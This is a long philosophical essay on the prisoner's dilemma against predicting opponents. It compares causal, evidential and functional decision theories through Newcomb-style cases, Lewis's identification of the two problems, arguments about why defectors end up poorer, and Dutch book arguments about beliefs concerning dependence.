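If humanity knew that the paperclip maker would cooperate regardless, cooperating would save one billion fewer people than defecting and gain only two paperclips. But if the paperclip maker were a perfect predicting cooperator, humanity would save two billion people by cooperating and one billion by defecting. Anyone who thinks this comparison should guide the choice has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on goodwill towards the opponent. Yudkowsky doesn't say in his essay which move he would make, and he pointed out to commenters that he had never said he would defect.

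### When a predictor can lose

Rose receives 3 by defecting against a predicting cooperator only if it wrongly predicted that she would cooperate. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, about one defector in ten gets the 3, and if it is never wrong, none do.

With a perfect predictor, two of the four cells in the payoff table never occur. In the comments under Soares's essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, one reader proposed deleting such cells before applying any decision theory, so that even a follower of CDT would compare only 2 with 1 and cooperate. Others replied that the hard part is specifying which outcomes to delete, and that often an outcome is only very improbable. Causal theorists such as Harper would not accept the deletion.

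When a defector gets 3 from a predicting cooperator, the opponent is the one with the false belief. That belief may have been reasonable, like Ann's about the mislabelled taps, if most people resembling this player do cooperate. The 3 also doesn't show that the defector chose well. An evidential theorist will say that, against a predictor that is right nine times in ten, she chose an expected payoff of 1.2 over one of 1.8 and was lucky. A causal theorist will say that she chose well, and would say the same if she had received 1.

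Whether a player can plan to defect after being predicted to cooperate depends on what the predictor bases its prediction on. If it can detect only her present intentions, she might sincerely intend to cooperate and then change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this difficulty for players whose intentions others can see, since it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when she would benefit from ignoring it. A better predictor would foresee the change of mind.

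Suppose instead that the predictor looks up only Rose's profession, and expects her to cooperate because she is a librarian and most librarians do. Rose knows this, and she has no reason to think that the librarians in its records reasoned as she does. She should then be equally confident that it has cooperated whether she cooperates or defects, so a equals b and all four theories recommend defecting. Although this opponent makes predictions, and may be right about most librarians, Rose's choice is the same as it would be against an unconditional cooperator.

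### Not knowing which kind of opponent it is

Players are rarely certain what kind of opponent they face. Let q be a player's credence that her opponent is a perfect predicting cooperator, u her credence that it is an unconditional cooperator, and d that it is an unconditional defector. These are the only possibilities, so q + u + d = 1.

Suppose she counts the prediction as varying with her choice, as followers of EDT and FDT do. If she cooperates, she gets 2 from the predictor, 2 from the unconditional cooperator and 0 from the defector. If she defects, she gets 1, 3 and 1. So

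value of cooperating = 2q + 2u

value of defecting = q + 3u + d = 1 + 2u

lead of cooperating = 2q − 1

Cooperating is better exactly when q is greater than 1/2, meaning her opponent is more likely than not to be a predictor. The split between u and d doesn't matter, because defecting gains her 1 against both an unconditional cooperator (3 instead of 2) and an unconditional defector (1 instead of 0). Against a predictor, cooperating gains her 1 (2 instead of 1). If the predictor sometimes errs, she needs a higher q, for instance above 0.625 if it is right nine times in ten.

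The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of ways to respond to another player's move also includes doing the opposite. An opponent who cooperates only when it predicts defection would give her 3 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If she has credence w that she faces such an opponent, q must exceed 1/2 + w for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

The threshold of 1/2 and the irrelevance of u and d both come from the payoffs. In general, cooperating is better when

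q(R − P) > u(T − R) + d(P − S)

With Collins's prison terms, the three differences in brackets are 4 years, 1 year and 5 years. If everyone who isn't a predictor stays silent unconditionally, staying silent is better once q exceeds 1/5. If all the non-predictors confess unconditionally, q has to exceed 5/9. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000, mutual defection pays $1,000, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. In that version, a player should cooperate if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that her opponent is a perfect predictor. So how often people ought to cooperate with strangers depends heavily on the stakes, even among people who agree about the rule.

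A follower of CDT defects at every value of q, including 1.

Nora and Joan both follow EDT and both face a stranger, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| | Predictor (q) | Unconditional cooperator (u) | Unconditional defector (d) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Joan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Nora cooperates and Joan defects. Both think a cooperator would meet cooperation nine times in ten, but Nora thinks a defector would meet it one time in ten, while Joan thinks six times in ten.

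If the stranger is a perfect predictor, Joan gets 1 and Nora gets 2. Joan's decision rule isn't at fault, because she would have cooperated if she had had Nora's credences. If the stranger is an unconditional cooperator, Joan gets 3 and Nora gets 2. In each case, the mistaken player gets 1 less than she could have. Whether either woman was unreasonable depends on her evidence, and a credence of 0.3 can be reasonable even for a player who turns out to face a predictor.

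Joan's mistake is much easier to discover, since a payoff of 1 would reveal it, as it did to Iris. If Nora has mistaken an unconditional cooperator for a predictor, she receives the 2 she expected, so she could play such opponents for years without finding out that she was giving up 1 each time. Watching other cooperators wouldn't help her, because both kinds of opponent cooperate with cooperators. She would need to see someone defect and receive 3, which would show that the opponent was not a perfect predictor. Iris could likewise have seen her opponent cooperate many times and still been wrong about it, if everyone she had watched was a cooperator.

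### An opponent that runs the player's own theory

Some examples from the discussion under Soares's essay make it hard to keep treating an opponent's type as a fact about the opponent alone. In one, 99 percent of a population follow UDT and 1 percent follow CDT. They play one-shot games in pairs, and no player knows which theory their opponent follows. UDT followers reason that their opponent will almost certainly choose as they do, so they cooperate, and they average 1.98. CDT followers defect and average 2.98.

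The followers of UDT are twins to one another. To a follower of CDT, they are in effect unconditional cooperators, since their moves don't depend on hers even in a functional decision theorist's sense. She exploits them without any error of belief, and defecting is right for her under every theory. They can't match her success by all defecting, because each would then get 1.

In another example, the opponent seems to cooperate unconditionally. Before the game, a reliable announcer called Omega tells the player that this opponent will do whatever UDT would recommend to someone who had heard the announcement. A player who follows UDT cooperates, and so does the opponent. A player who follows CDT works out that the opponent will cooperate with anyone, so they defect and get 3. The commenter who proposed this example presented it as a case where CDT does better even though nobody reads the player's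 mind.

One objection was that the story doesn't specify what the opponent would have done if UDT had recommended defecting. The proposer then stipulated that the opponent works out UDT's recommendation and acts on it. A defender of UDT replied that such an opponent isn't an unconditional cooperator, because if UDT recommended defecting, the opponent would defect too, and the follower of UDT would get 1 instead of 2. The proposer answered that the program makes the same move against every player, and that a program which always cooperates is an unconditional cooperator, however strangely it is written.

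The payoffs show why they could not agree:

| | Opponent does what UDT recommends | Opponent does what CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Player follows UDT | 2 | 1 |
| Player follows CDT | 3 | 1 |

The proposer compared players within a column, where the opponent stays the same and CDT never does worse. The defender compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, where each player meets an opponent that runs the same theory as she does, and the follower of UDT does better. The defender's comparison is the relevant one if someone built the opponent by copying whichever theory the player follows, because a change in her theory would have changed the opponent too. If the opponent runs UDT by coincidence, it would have stayed the same, so the proposer's comparison is relevant. A comment on another forum post, *Lucky Omega Problem*, draws a related distinction between a problem in which Omega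 always simulates the player's own program and one in which it picks a program at random and happens to pick hers.

The follower of UDT has no false belief in either case. She knows that the opponent will cooperate and that it would cooperate with anyone, but she treats its move as depending on hers because both follow from the same recommendation. The defender suggested that she might defect only if she was the real player, using some detail that distinguished her from the version of her inside the opponent, as if one were red and the other blue. The proposer ruled this out by giving the simulated version random memories of its own, so that she could not tell which she was. She could then get the 3 only by following a different theory, because if she chose differently while following UDT, the opponent would have reached the same conclusion.

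## The causal defence of defecting

A follower of CDT gets 3 when she meets an opponent that happens to run UDT. Against a perfect predicting cooperator she gets 1, as Maud did, and she knows beforehand that she will. Her case for defecting anyway has four premises:

1. The opponent has already cooperated or defected, and nothing Maud does now can affect which.
2. If it has cooperated, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
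3. If it has defected, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. If one act has a better result than another in every situation the agent might be in, and neither act affects which situation that is, she should choose the better act.

Maud should therefore defect. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in any premise, so she can accept the argument even if she is certain that the predictor foresaw her move.

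Premise 4 needs its condition about what the acts affect. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a dominance principle without that condition, which says to choose one act over another if it does better in every state of the world. By that principle, a player should defect even against a copier, although her own move causes the copier's move.

A perfect predictor casts some doubt on premise 1. Suppose it never errs because it watched Maud move and then travelled back in time. Then her move would have caused the prediction, and she should treat the predictor as a copier. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calls predicting in advance a good way to keep the prediction independent of the choice, but adds in a footnote, citing his paper on time travel, that this method may not be infallible. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*,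 worries similarly about predictors that are right with probability 1, and suggests giving them a tiny chance of error. Maud can accept this, since defecting leads by 1 at any level of accuracy.

Most of her critics accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, because they think a non-causal link between her act and the prediction also matters.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Many philosophers had noticed that the prisoner's dilemma resembles Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued that they are the same problem, and that a prisoner's dilemma contains it twice, once for each player. In his version, each of two prisoners may take a thousand dollars. If a prisoner declines the money, the other one receives a million. Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting", because he considers it rational. Each prisoner's situation meets three conditions:

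1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner doesn't take his thousand.

The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have the same form. Defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff, and her opponent's cooperation adds 2. She gets 3 if both happen and 0 if neither does.

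Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions. Its third is that the player receives the million if and only if someone predicts that she won't take the thousand. Lewis removes the inessential parts of this condition until the other prisoner can take the predictor's place. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the player can't affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about her either, since a computer could run the predictive process and trigger a machine that puts the money in the box. The million only has to depend on a process whose outcome could justify a prediction.

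The obvious process of this kind is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the player in a replica of her situation and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model or a pattern of beads on an abacus. It needn't be very reliable, because with these sums causal and evidential theorists disagree even when the process is right only slightly more than half the time. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. If his choice is the predictive process, the player receives her million if and only if he declines his thousand, which is the third condition of the prisoner's dilemma.

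Lewis concludes that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner and people who take one box hold one opinion "in two guises". He disagrees with both, and would defect however alike the prisoners were and however certain he was that they would choose alike. Some philosophers don't trust their intuitions about a case as odd as Newcomb's. Because Lewis treats the two problems as the same, he can reply that prisoner's dilemmas are deplorably common in real life.

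Maud's defence doesn't need the step from predictor to replica, because her opponent is a predictor and she therefore faces Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The step matters for players who face a twin, or a stranger who somewhat resembles them. If Lewis is right, a philosopher can't consistently defend Maud while blaming someone who defects against a twin, unless the twin's move depends causally on that person's move.

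### Whether the two problems are really one

Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that being nearly certain of a match is not enough to make a prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem. Suppose Rose is 99 percent sure that she will cooperate, and 99 percent sure that her opponent will too, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. She should be about 98 percent sure that their moves will match. But if she learned that she was going to defect, she would still be 99 percent sure that her opponent would cooperate. So even under EDT, cooperating has an expected value of 1.98 and defecting 2.98. If her opponent were her twin, learning that she was going to defect would lead her to expect the twin to defect too.

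Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they refute Lewis. The other prisoner is a good replica because he reasons as the player does, and two people can be likely to make the same choice without reasoning alike. Sobel's distinction matters to anyone who argues for cooperation from similarity, since knowing that most people cooperate, and that she probably will too, doesn't help Rose. The distinction doesn't affect Maud's case, because her predictor would be right whichever move she made.

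José Luis Bermúdez made a more radical objection in 2013. On his reading, Lewis's argument works only if the players are highly confident that each is a good replica of the other. But players that confident regard two of the four outcomes as practically impossible, so Bermúdez argues that they can't believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. Lewis's argument requires only some process that could justify a prediction, and the other prisoner's choice is such a process even if the prediction it would justify is weak. Céspedes also sided with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013). Mark Walker objected that Bermúdez was assuming the prisoner's dilemma to be harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem.

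Bermúdez answered Walker differently. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of strategic choice, in which each player has to think about what another chooser will do, while Newcomb's problem is one of parametric choice, in which a single agent chooses and the environment fixes everything else. He doesn't count the predictor as a player because it practically knows what the agent will do, doesn't really choose, and has no preferences among the outcomes. Walker denied that the distinction could support his argument. Badici disputes each point about the predictor, arguing that a reliable predictor can still be wrong, could have acted otherwise, and presumably prefers true predictions to false ones.

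Bermúdez has a better case against the predicting cooperator than these replies suggest. An opponent that cooperates whenever it predicts cooperation follows a fixed policy, and a preference for true predictions wouldn't explain why it cooperates. It is doubtful that such an opponent is playing a prisoner's dilemma, even if Maud's payoffs fit one. If it isn't, there is one less reason to call mutual defection the equilibrium of her game, since equilibrium depends on both players' payoffs. But her argument for defecting is no weaker, because none of its four premises is about the opponent's payoffs or whether she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

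### Why defectors end up poorer

Cooperators end up with more on average than defectors against a good predictor, and everyone, including the defectors, can foresee this. Weatherson quotes a 2012 version of the objection by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who conclude that CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answered an earlier form of the taunt on behalf of people who take both boxes: "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The opaque box was empty when they chose, so the most they could get was a thousand. In Maud's case, the predictor had defected, so the most she could get was 1. Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, so that nobody thinks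 the choice causes the reward.

Lewis had hoped that both sides could accept this moral, but found that they couldn't. His reason, put in terms of the payoffs used here, is that no opponent can cooperate exactly when it predicts the move that is irrational under EDT, and tell the player so. If cooperating were the irrational move, a cooperator could expect 2 and a defector 1, which would make cooperating rational under EDT. If defecting were the irrational move, a defector could expect 3 and a cooperator 0, which would make defecting rational. If neither were irrational, the opponent would always defect, and cooperating would be irrational because it would bring 0 instead of 1. A follower of EDT can therefore never know, as Maud does, that a predictor is about to reward everyone except her for choosing irrationally. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep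 its view of what the money proves.

Others have questioned whether the comparison between cooperators and defectors is fair. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. The equivalent in a prisoner's dilemma is an opponent that cooperates only with blue-eyed people. If a blue-eyed player always cooperates and a green-eyed one always defects, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, but the blue-eyed player could have had 3 by defecting. Wells thinks people who take one box are in the same position, because they tend to have some property of the brain that the predictor scans for, and people with that property get better opportunities.

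An evidential theorist can accept what Wells says about eyes and still keep the objection to Maud. A player who knows the colour of her eyes learns nothing about her opponent from her own choice, so, as Wells points out, she should defect under EDT too. But Maud's only evidence of what her brain scan showed is what she is going to do.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box on a game show, and Chloe, who took both. Erica thinks it is fair to compare two people's winnings if they had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By that standard, she and Chloe faced the same choice, and Chloe did worse. After several failed attempts to define a fair comparison, Chloe separates the money people are given from the money their choices bring them. Nobody would judge an investor by the size of an inheritance. She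 calculates what a choice earned by taking the person's winnings and subtracting what the other choice would have brought in the same circumstances. By this measure every defector earns 1 and every cooperator loses 1, even though the cooperators end up with more.

Gallow has Erica point out a drawback of Chloe's measure. In another game, envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right nine times in ten. People who take Y get $20, while people who take X average $10. But someone who takes Y could have averaged $90 by taking X in the same circumstances, so she wastes $70, while someone who takes X wastes only $10. Chloe therefore takes X. Her account of how rational people can end up poor is consistent, but here she turns down a certain $20 for an average of $10, which is harder to accept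 than taking an extra thousand dollars from a transparent box.

Thinking about averages can also lead people to imagine repeated play, which can change the problem. Chloe says she would reconsider if taking one box today caused the predictor to expect it tomorrow. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating today gives up 1 and would bring 2 tomorrow if it turned the opponent's next defection into cooperation. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) uses Lewis's identity to argue that taking both boxes is right in a single play and taking one box is right if the game repeats indefinitely, and offers this to explain why each answer appeals to people. Maud plays once, and the averages her critics cite must come from plays that don't influence one another.

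### Electric shocks and signalling games

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, wrote a short play in which both CDT and EDT look absurd. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether that person will touch it. The results are:

| | Outlet predicted no touch | Outlet predicted a touch |
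|---|---|---|
| Doesn't touch | Nothing happens | A worse shock, delivered remotely |
| Touches | A pleasant melody | An ordinary shock |

Causey's possible outcomes, from best to worst, are the melody, nothing, the ordinary shock and the worse shock. His payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with touching the outlet as defecting. Whatever the outlet has predicted, he does better by touching it. But the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody, and the visitors and first-year students who leave the outlets alone walk past unharmed.

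Causey also used to touch the outlets one floor up, but he stopped as soon as he learned that they were ordinary ones. Touching them was an error of belief, like Iris's. He has made no such mistake about the special outlets, since he correctly expects a shock every time he touches one.

His visitor then meets Professor Evidentia, who proposes to shock her for her own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would do this today, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks then. Evidentia doesn't know whether that happened, but she reasons that the visitor's total will almost certainly be one if she gives the shock now and almost certainly twenty if she doesn't. The visitor remembers last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. She does this because if she knew the answer, she would see no point in giving the shock. The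 device would have foreseen that and given the visitor the twenty shocks.

The visitor calls both professors irrational. But the two choices have the same structure, where giving the shock corresponds to cooperating, and hardly any decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are wrong. Elga doesn't think we should look for such a view. He suspects that the details of the stories mislead people in at least one case, perhaps because they can't quite believe that an outlet on a wall isn't an ordinary outlet. A defender of either theory therefore has to explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting. For the causal side, Elga mentions the reply that people like Causey nearly always face a choice between two shocks, and that there is no shame in taking the milder one.

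There are also games in which the followers of EDT are the ones who foreseeably end up poorer. In Weatherson's, a player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon hears the announcement but can't see the coin, and guesses how it landed. The demon has also predicted, almost without fail, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. The player receives:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
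|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "down" | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everyone should announce "up". The theories disagree about tails. If the player announces "up" after tails as well, the demon will almost certainly have foreseen it, will learn nothing from the announcement, and will guess at random, which gives her an average of 34. If she announces "down", the demon will have foreseen that and will work out that the coin landed tails, and she will get 44. Under EDT she should therefore announce "down". But a player with this plan always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

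Under the causal theory Gallow defends, the player compares the two announcements while holding the demon's prediction fixed. If the demon predicted "up", announcing "up" is better by 12, and if it predicted "down", announcing "down" is better by only 4. She announces "up", the demon never learns anything, and she averages 127 over both results of the coin.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. If the 400 in the table were 50, the theory's followers would average 39.5 and do worse than followers of EDT. But the two theories differ only after tails, when that number doesn't matter. Weatherson also warns against treating CDT as one theory here. Causal theorists give at least four different answers when neither act is better under both predictions. They all agree when one act is better under both, as defecting is for Maud.

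Wells had earlier devised a game in which EDT does worse than every version of CDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has foreseen her choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and he foresaw that she would take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he foresaw that she would pay. In the other two cases, he set the light by tossing a coin. She can look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

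A follower of EDT who looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. If it is on, paying is a sign that the predictor foresaw payment, and in that case the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. If it is off, taking the box free is a sign that the box holds the bill. She can foresee that she would waste $3,000 if she looked, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free. She loses $1,000 a round on average, while a follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box free anyway and gains $1,000.

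Here a fair coin determines what is in the box for everyone, so the follower of EDT can't complain that others had better opportunities. Ahmed replied that the comparison is still unfair, because the two players know different things about how they will choose later. Weatherson points out that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one player thinks the opaque box is full and the other thinks it is empty. Maud is therefore excused too if this difference excuses the follower of EDT.

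Average returns measure how well people do when they have a certain rule and others respond to their having it. Maud can agree that people with a different rule do better against predictors. To criticise her act on this basis, a critic needs the further premise that an act is right if it comes from the rule that does best on average. Evidential theorists can't use this premise, because their own rule does worse in Weatherson's game. The premise is more promising for theorists who evaluate whole policies, and Weatherson explicitly exempts Levinstein and Soares from his argument.

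### Rational acts and rational dispositions

Maud may even wish she had been a cooperator. Wells compares a two-boxer's envy of a one-boxer to a green-eyed player's envy of a blue-eyed one. Both envy the other player's luck, not her choices. But people can sometimes change their dispositions, unlike their eye colour.

Gauthier thinks it rational for a straightforward maximiser, who always chooses the act that is best for herself at the time, to make such a change and become a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with likely cooperators even when she could gain by defecting. He assumes only that players can read each other well enough, not perfectly. Suppose an opponent cooperates with anyone it takes for a constrained maximiser, and reads people correctly nine times in ten. A constrained maximiser who treats it as a likely cooperator averages 1.8, and a straightforward maximiser 1.2.

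EDT assigned these numbers to Rose's acts, but here a causal theorist has to accept them too, because the choice is between dispositions. Someone who becomes a constrained maximiser before the opponent reads her causes the opponent to see a constrained maximiser, whereas choosing an act does not affect what the opponent sees.

Gauthier then argues, as MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*, that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility a person can attain in practice, and that once she has it, it is rational to act on it. Causal theorists accept the first claim and deny the second. By the time the constrained maximiser acts, her opponent has already cooperated, and she gives up 1 by not defecting. It was rational for her to acquire the disposition, just as it can be rational to lock away money that one will later want to spend, but the benefit came from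 the opponent's reading of her and not from the act. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) reject this separation of disposition from act, and argue for taking one box on the ground that a rational choice has to follow through on the state of mind that the predictor detected.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the change is irrevocable. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that players whose intentions others can see may do better by following fixed protocols than by reconsidering when the time comes. A player with such a protocol has no choice left to make at the last moment, so the question of whether it is rational to cooperate then applies only to players who could still defect and decide not to.

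### What Maud would pay to change

Suppose that the predictor will scan Maud on Wednesday and she will play on Friday. On Monday, someone offers her a pill that will make her cooperate. If she takes it, the predictor will foresee cooperation and she will get 2. If she doesn't, it will foresee defection and she will get 1. Taking the pill causes the better result, so under CDT she should be willing to pay any price below 1 for it.

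If the predictor scanned her on Sunday, she should refuse the pill on Monday even if it is free. The predictor has already moved, and the pill would only make her cooperate, which gets her 1 less whether the predictor cooperated or defected. A perfect predictor would have foreseen whether she would take the pill, so people who take it still get 2 and people who refuse still get 1. She is back in Newcomb's problem, with taking the pill in place of cooperating, and CDT gives the same answer as before.

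Suppose she doesn't know when the scan takes place, and let s be her credence that it comes after Monday. The pill gains her 1 with probability s and loses her 1 with probability 1 − s, so its expected value is 2s − 1. She should take it only if she thinks the scan will more likely than not come after Monday.

She would do better still with a pill that made her cooperate only with predictors who scan her after she takes it, and defect against all others. A follower of CDT who can redesign herself has no reason to become a follower of EDT or FDT, since she would then cooperate with predictors whose predictions she can no longer influence. The same applies to twins. A duplicate made on Wednesday will inherit the change she made on Monday, so she gains by becoming someone who cooperates with it. She has no such reason to cooperate with a duplicate that already existed on Sunday, because her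 pill does not affect it.

Followers of CDT would pay to stop following it. Some people count this against CDT, but if it is a flaw, EDT shares it. Wells notes that in the game with the light, a follower of EDT would gladly bind herself in advance to choose as a follower of CDT does. Elga makes a related point about Causey, who works in a building full of scanning outlets and has never tried to become a person who leaves them alone. It may be fair to call him irrational for not trying, but this criticizes what he failed to do before the scans, and CDT supports that criticism.

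The same complaint could apply to Maud. If she knew on Monday that the scan was coming on Wednesday and turned down a cheap pill, she broke her own rule that day and lost 1 as a result. If she wrongly believed the scan was over, she lost the same amount because of that false belief. Either way, a causal theorist would say she was right to defect on Friday.

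## Whether the causal theorist's beliefs about dependence are mistaken

Maud defects because she believes the predictor would have made the same move whatever she did. If that belief is false, there may be nothing wrong with her decision rule. A follower of CDT weighs the effects of her acts, so she will choose badly if she is wrong about those effects. This happened to the player who didn't know that a computer was copying her move, and several writers think Maud has made a similar mistake.

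### Leaving out the outcomes that the prediction excludes

In the simplest version of this diagnosis, Maud's payoff table has too many cells. Deleting the two that a perfect prediction rules out leaves a short table, with 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and a follower of CDT who works from it cooperates. Supporters of the short table argue that a decision theory only picks the best act in whatever model the agent supplies, and can't be used to find out how the world works. In their view, someone who uses all four cells has left out the most important thing she knows about her opponent, and has in effect solved the problem for an opponent who guesses.

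Some supporters also think that once a perfect predictor has foreseen defection, Maud can no longer cooperate, so she has no choice left to make. They would place the decision before the prediction, when something settles how Maud will reason, because that causes both the prediction and her move. At that point, CDT recommends cooperating.

But CDT already recommended that Maud pay for a pill before the Wednesday scan, and this didn't settle what she should do on Friday. She does deliberate on Friday, even if someone could have worked out beforehand how her deliberation would end. To evaluate cooperating then, a follower of CDT changes the act in her causal model and leaves everything before it fixed, including the prediction. In the short table, the prediction changes with the act. Whoever draws the table must either assume that the act causes the prediction, which nearly everyone denies,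 or evaluate the act by something other than its effects.

Spohn and Poellinger both try to give CDT a better model without assuming backward causation. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn defends taking one box with what he calls reflexive decision models, which include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause an action. In a reply, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger reaches the same answer by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. Both change what the agent puts into her model. But a traditional causal theorist would deny that the additions should affect a choice made after the prediction, and would therefore see them as a change to the decision rule.

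The short table also works only for a predictor that never errs. If the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, all four outcomes are possible, so the table needs its other two cells back and a follower of CDT defects again. It would be odd for one error in a thousand games to change the choice. The obvious way to avoid this is to keep all four cells and weight each by its probability given the act, which makes cooperating worth 1.998 and defecting 1.002. These are the values EDT assigns, so someone who repairs the table this way has changed the decision rule.

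Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, also argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor as a special case, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. If he is right, people who would cooperate with a perfect predictor but defect against a nearly perfect one are mistaken in at least one of the two cases.

### Outcomes that are certain not to happen

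A causal theorist can accept that two of Maud's outcomes will never occur and still use them to evaluate her acts. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a player who may take one of two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both contain $100 if a predictor foresaw that she would take Lefty, and both contain $10 if it foresaw that she would take Righty. She is certain that the prediction is accurate.

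Taking Lefty is good news, because it means she gets $100 and not $10. Under EDT, she should be willing to pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. Under CDT, she has no reason to prefer either box. She is certain that she won't take Righty and find $100, but if Lefty contains $100, so does Righty, and she would get the same amount by taking it. Similarly, Maud is certain that she won't cooperate and get 0, but the 0 belongs in her table because that is what she would get by cooperating if the predictor has defected.

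Gallow thinks people prefer Lefty because they confuse control over what they believe with control over what is true. The player can make it reasonable to expect $100 by leaning towards Lefty, but she can't put $100 in the boxes. To correct this confusion, Gallow imagines a friend who can see inside them. If the friend sees $100 in each box, paying $90 for Lefty looks pointless, and it looks just as pointless if the friend sees $10 in each.

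A supporter of the short table need not be persuaded. If the friend also trusts the predictor, then on seeing $100 the friend knows that the player will take Lefty. The friend is therefore certain that the player won't take Righty and get $100 for free, and the dispute is about whether possibilities ruled out in this way should guide a choice. Still, Gallow's example makes the causal position easier to understand. When Maud says she could have cooperated, she means that cooperating was available to her, and she can believe that while being sure she wasn't going to do it.

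### Betting against a causal theorist

Nobody can check Maud's belief about dependence directly, but we can see which bets it leads her to accept. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to show that beliefs like hers lead to a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss.

Demski first used the Death in Damascus problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory. A man in Damascus can stay there or run to another city. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. If the man expects to stay, he should run, and if he expects to run, he should stay. In Demski's version, a follower of CDT ends up equally likely to do either and thinks he has a 50 percent chance of surviving whichever he chooses.

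As part of his choice, the man can buy a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. By his causal expectations, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he buys it. After he acts, but before he learns anything else, he can receive 0.5 in return for paying 3 if he survives. He now knows which city he chose and believes that Death foresaw it, so he doesn't expect to have to pay, and he accepts. If he does survive, the two payments of 3 cancel out. Either way, he loses 0.5, because he has paid 1 and received 0.5.

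The man can foresee all this when he buys the side bet, but he buys it anyway. He will get the second offer and accept it whether or not he accepts the first, so the side bet still looks to him like a gain of 0.5.

Demski later replaced this argument with a more general one that applies whenever an act's causal value differs from its value conditional on the agent performing it. It applies to Rose, who thought her predictor was right 90% of the time and that she was equally likely to cooperate or defect, so for her cooperating had a causal value of 1 and a conditional value of 1.8.

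Before Rose decides, a bookmaker offers her a bet that applies only if she cooperates. She wins 1 if the predictor has also cooperated and loses 1 if it has defected. The bet is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 to her, so she buys it for 0.2. While she is choosing her move, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 0.1. If she follows CDT, her credence that the predictor has cooperated is now 0.5, whichever move she is considering. She values the bet at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if she cooperates, and the bet is off if she defects. She therefore sells it in both cases and is certain to lose 0.1.

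One could object that Rose has learned something between the two offers, since someone who considers cooperating supposes that she will cooperate. Demski answers that she has made no new observation. And even if she had learned something, she could have known beforehand that she would sell the bet whatever she learned, so she shouldn't have bought it. The bookmaker doesn't cheat her either, because he needs to know only her probabilities.

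Demski concluded that an agent's counterfactual expectations should agree with her conditional ones. He uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that evaluates acts by asking what would happen if the agent performed them. In the later version he says that the argument limits what an agent may believe about dependence and doesn't favour EDT over CDT. Rose should then have credence 0.9 that the predictor would cooperate if she cooperated, and 0.1 that it would cooperate if she defected. A follower of CDT with those credences would cooperate, so on this account Rose's mistake is in her belief about dependence.

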